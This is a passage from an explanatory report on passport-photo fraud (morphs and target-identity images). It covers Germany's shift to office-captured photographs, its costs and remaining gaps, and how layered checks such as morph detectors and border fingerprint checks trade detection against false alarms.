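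Staff don't always supervise photo capture at the office either. *Digitale Fotos für Aufenthaltsdokumente* (2025), from Berlin's Landesamt für Einwanderung (immigration office), calls the office's PointID devices self-service terminals. Brandenburg's *Digitales Passbild erforderlich* describes a photo box in a waiting area that applicants can use a day or two before their appointment. The official who later handles the application has to check that the picture shows the applicant.

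### Exceptions and effects

Germans who apply abroad may still hand in a paper photograph if the consulate's equipment can't photograph them. The consulate must then record the source of the photograph as "nicht verifizierbar" (not verifiable). In July 2025, Berlin's immigration office still required paper photographs for some documents, including the residence permits it puts in the passports of refugees from Ukraine.

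The new system had problems at first. Biometric Update's *Germany rolls out biometric kiosks to streamline digital ID issuance* cites social media users who said that terminals in Berlin weren't working in the first week and that some people still had to bring prints. In June 2025, a month after the rule took effect, no service for sending photographers' pictures was officially certified, according to heise online's *E-Passport Transfer to offer photo studios secure transfer of passport photos* (2025). A year later, the Bundesregierung counted two certified cloud services and four certified programs for photographers.

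Nobody can yet say whether the rule has reduced morphing. The government has no figures for morphs in German documents, because the police record suspected morphs together with other document forgery. They recorded 87,652 forgery cases in 2024 and 87,969 in 2025, so a fall of a few dozen morphs would not be noticeable in those totals.

### What it costs applicants

A photograph from a PointID terminal costs 6 euros. The members of parliament who questioned the government said studios usually charge between 10 and 30 euros, and pointed out that people can no longer avoid the cost by taking their own picture.

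Some local authorities said that the terminals didn't suit children under six or shorter than 1.2 metres. The government replied that the hardware is built for people between 1.2 and 2.1 metres tall, that others can use it with help or a raised seat, and that the manufacturer has since improved it for infants. Local authorities may choose not to offer photo capture. The interior ministry advised them to keep equipment for emergencies or make arrangements with a neighbouring authority, in case the local photographer falls ill or closes.

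The ministry's 2023 draft put the extra cost to public authorities at about 29.5 million euros a year, but that figure covers the whole ordinance, including home delivery of documents. The Bundesministerium des Innern's *Verordnung zur Entlastung der Bundespolizei und der Verwaltung* (2026), a revised version of the later ordinance, lists the new photograph procedure among several changes that required extra staff training and increased the work per application.

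Taking the photograph at the office doesn't add a trip for most German applicants, who already have to go there to give fingerprints. In a country where people apply by post or online, it would add a trip for everyone.

### Where applicants still supply the file

The United States still lets applicants supply their own photographs. PhotoForPass' *Passport Photo Online* advertises US passport photographs made from a picture on the customer's phone, and has a separate page for online renewals. CaraComp's *Where to Get a Passport Photo* (2026), a consumer guide that seems to describe US practice, says people can take the picture at home. Both pages are commercial rather than official.

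If a service crops the picture or changes its background, an honest applicant submits an edited file, and the office can't tell from the route the file took whether someone also altered the face. PhotoForPass also offers photographs in the British, Irish and Canadian formats, which suggests that applicants for those passports may supply their own, though it doesn't show how the offices receive them.

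### What remains after the switch

Trusted capture doesn't affect documents already in use. A ten-year German passport issued on the last day of the transition period is valid until the summer of 2035, and any doctored photograph in it will keep working until then.

Renewals could expose some of these photographs, because the office now gets a trusted picture of A and can compare it with the old one. German offices keep the old photograph at least until they issue a new document, and at most until five years after the old document expires. Ageing and imperfect transfer make this check less reliable, as they do other comparisons at renewal. A can avoid the comparison by not renewing, but then B can no longer use the passport once it expires.

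Border officers can also check the fingerprints or iris images that some passports contain. Ngan and Grother recommend this when morphing is suspected, because authorities often collect these records in person and they are less likely to have been manipulated. If the fingerprints on the chip are A's, B should fail the check however well B's face matches the photograph. The check works equally well against morphs and target-identity images, and it also works for passports issued before the rules changed.

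Ngan and Grother also suggest that automated gates could skip morph detection for passports from countries known to use live, attended enrolment, which would reduce false alarms. But the issuing country alone is a poor guide. In Germany, for example, some valid passports have photographs that applicants brought themselves, while others have photographs sent by photographers or taken at unattended terminals. The German register records where each new photograph came from, but a foreign gate wouldn't normally have access to that entry.

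Corrupt staff threaten every form of capture. An official could accept a file from outside the system or knowingly photograph the wrong person. Logs and certified equipment make this easier to trace, and a second official could compare the stored photograph with the applicant when handing over the document.

A physical alteration such as UniID's patch can also get past a trusted camera, because the camera records A's face as A has altered it. An attendant should notice a patch, but an unattended terminal may not detect it. Subtler changes in appearance are harder to rule out, and a detector that looks for signs of digital editing would find none.

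### Layers of checks

Where applicants still supply the photograph, an office can combine the four checks that Ngan and Grother suggest: the database search, the comparison with A's earlier photographs and the two kinds of morph detector. All four are aimed at morphs, so they don't protect equally well against target-identity images. The table includes three other measures.

| Layer | Effect on a target-identity image | Effect on a morph |
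|---|---|---|
| Attended capture | Keeps it out | Keeps it out |
| Database search | May find B under another name, if B is on file | May find A, B or both, with reduced scores |
| Comparison with A's earlier photographs | Strong if the recogniser matches the image only to B; weak if it still matches A | Score may be lower than usual, but less so if the morph is mostly A |
| Single-image morph detector | Probably little, because the picture contains no blended second face | Can find traces of morphing, mainly from familiar methods |
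| Differential morph detector | May react if the image is far from A; apparently untested | Useful, but weaker when the trusted photograph shows A |
| Detector for adversarial images | Can find the altered pixels; unproven on real passport photographs | Not designed for it |
| Fingerprint check at the border | Exposes B | Exposes B |

Calling the applicant in only when all four checks flag the photograph keeps false alarms low, but it could miss most doctored photographs. The table compares different rules, assuming that each check catches half of doctored photographs, wrongly flags 1% of unaltered ones, and makes its errors independently of the others.

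| The office calls the applicant in if | Doctored photographs caught | Honest applicants called in, per million |
|---|---|---|
| At least one check flags the photograph | 94% | About 39,400 |
| At least two checks do | 69% | About 590 |
| At least three do | 31% | About 4 |
| All four do | 6% | Fewer than 1 |

Under these assumptions, requiring two flags looks like a good compromise. But real checks aren't independent, because most of them rely on facial similarity, so the office would call in more honest people than the table shows. For first-time applicants, the office has only the search and the single-image detector.

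Requiring all four flags would be especially bad at catching target-identity images. If the single-image morph detector never flags them, the rule catches none, even when the picture plainly fails to match A's earlier photographs. An office that wants to stop both attacks should therefore take a new photograph whenever that match fails, even if no morph detector flags the picture.

The main argument for layered checks is that few people have to travel. If an office visit takes an hour, attended capture for a million applicants who could otherwise apply from home takes a million hours of their time. Calling in everyone flagged by at least one check takes about 39,400 hours in the example, but lets 6% of the doctored photographs through. Ngan and Grother similarly suggest redirecting flagged remote applicants to a staffed facility. They note that this assumes such facilities are widely accessible,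 and a stricter detector setting would send more honest people there.
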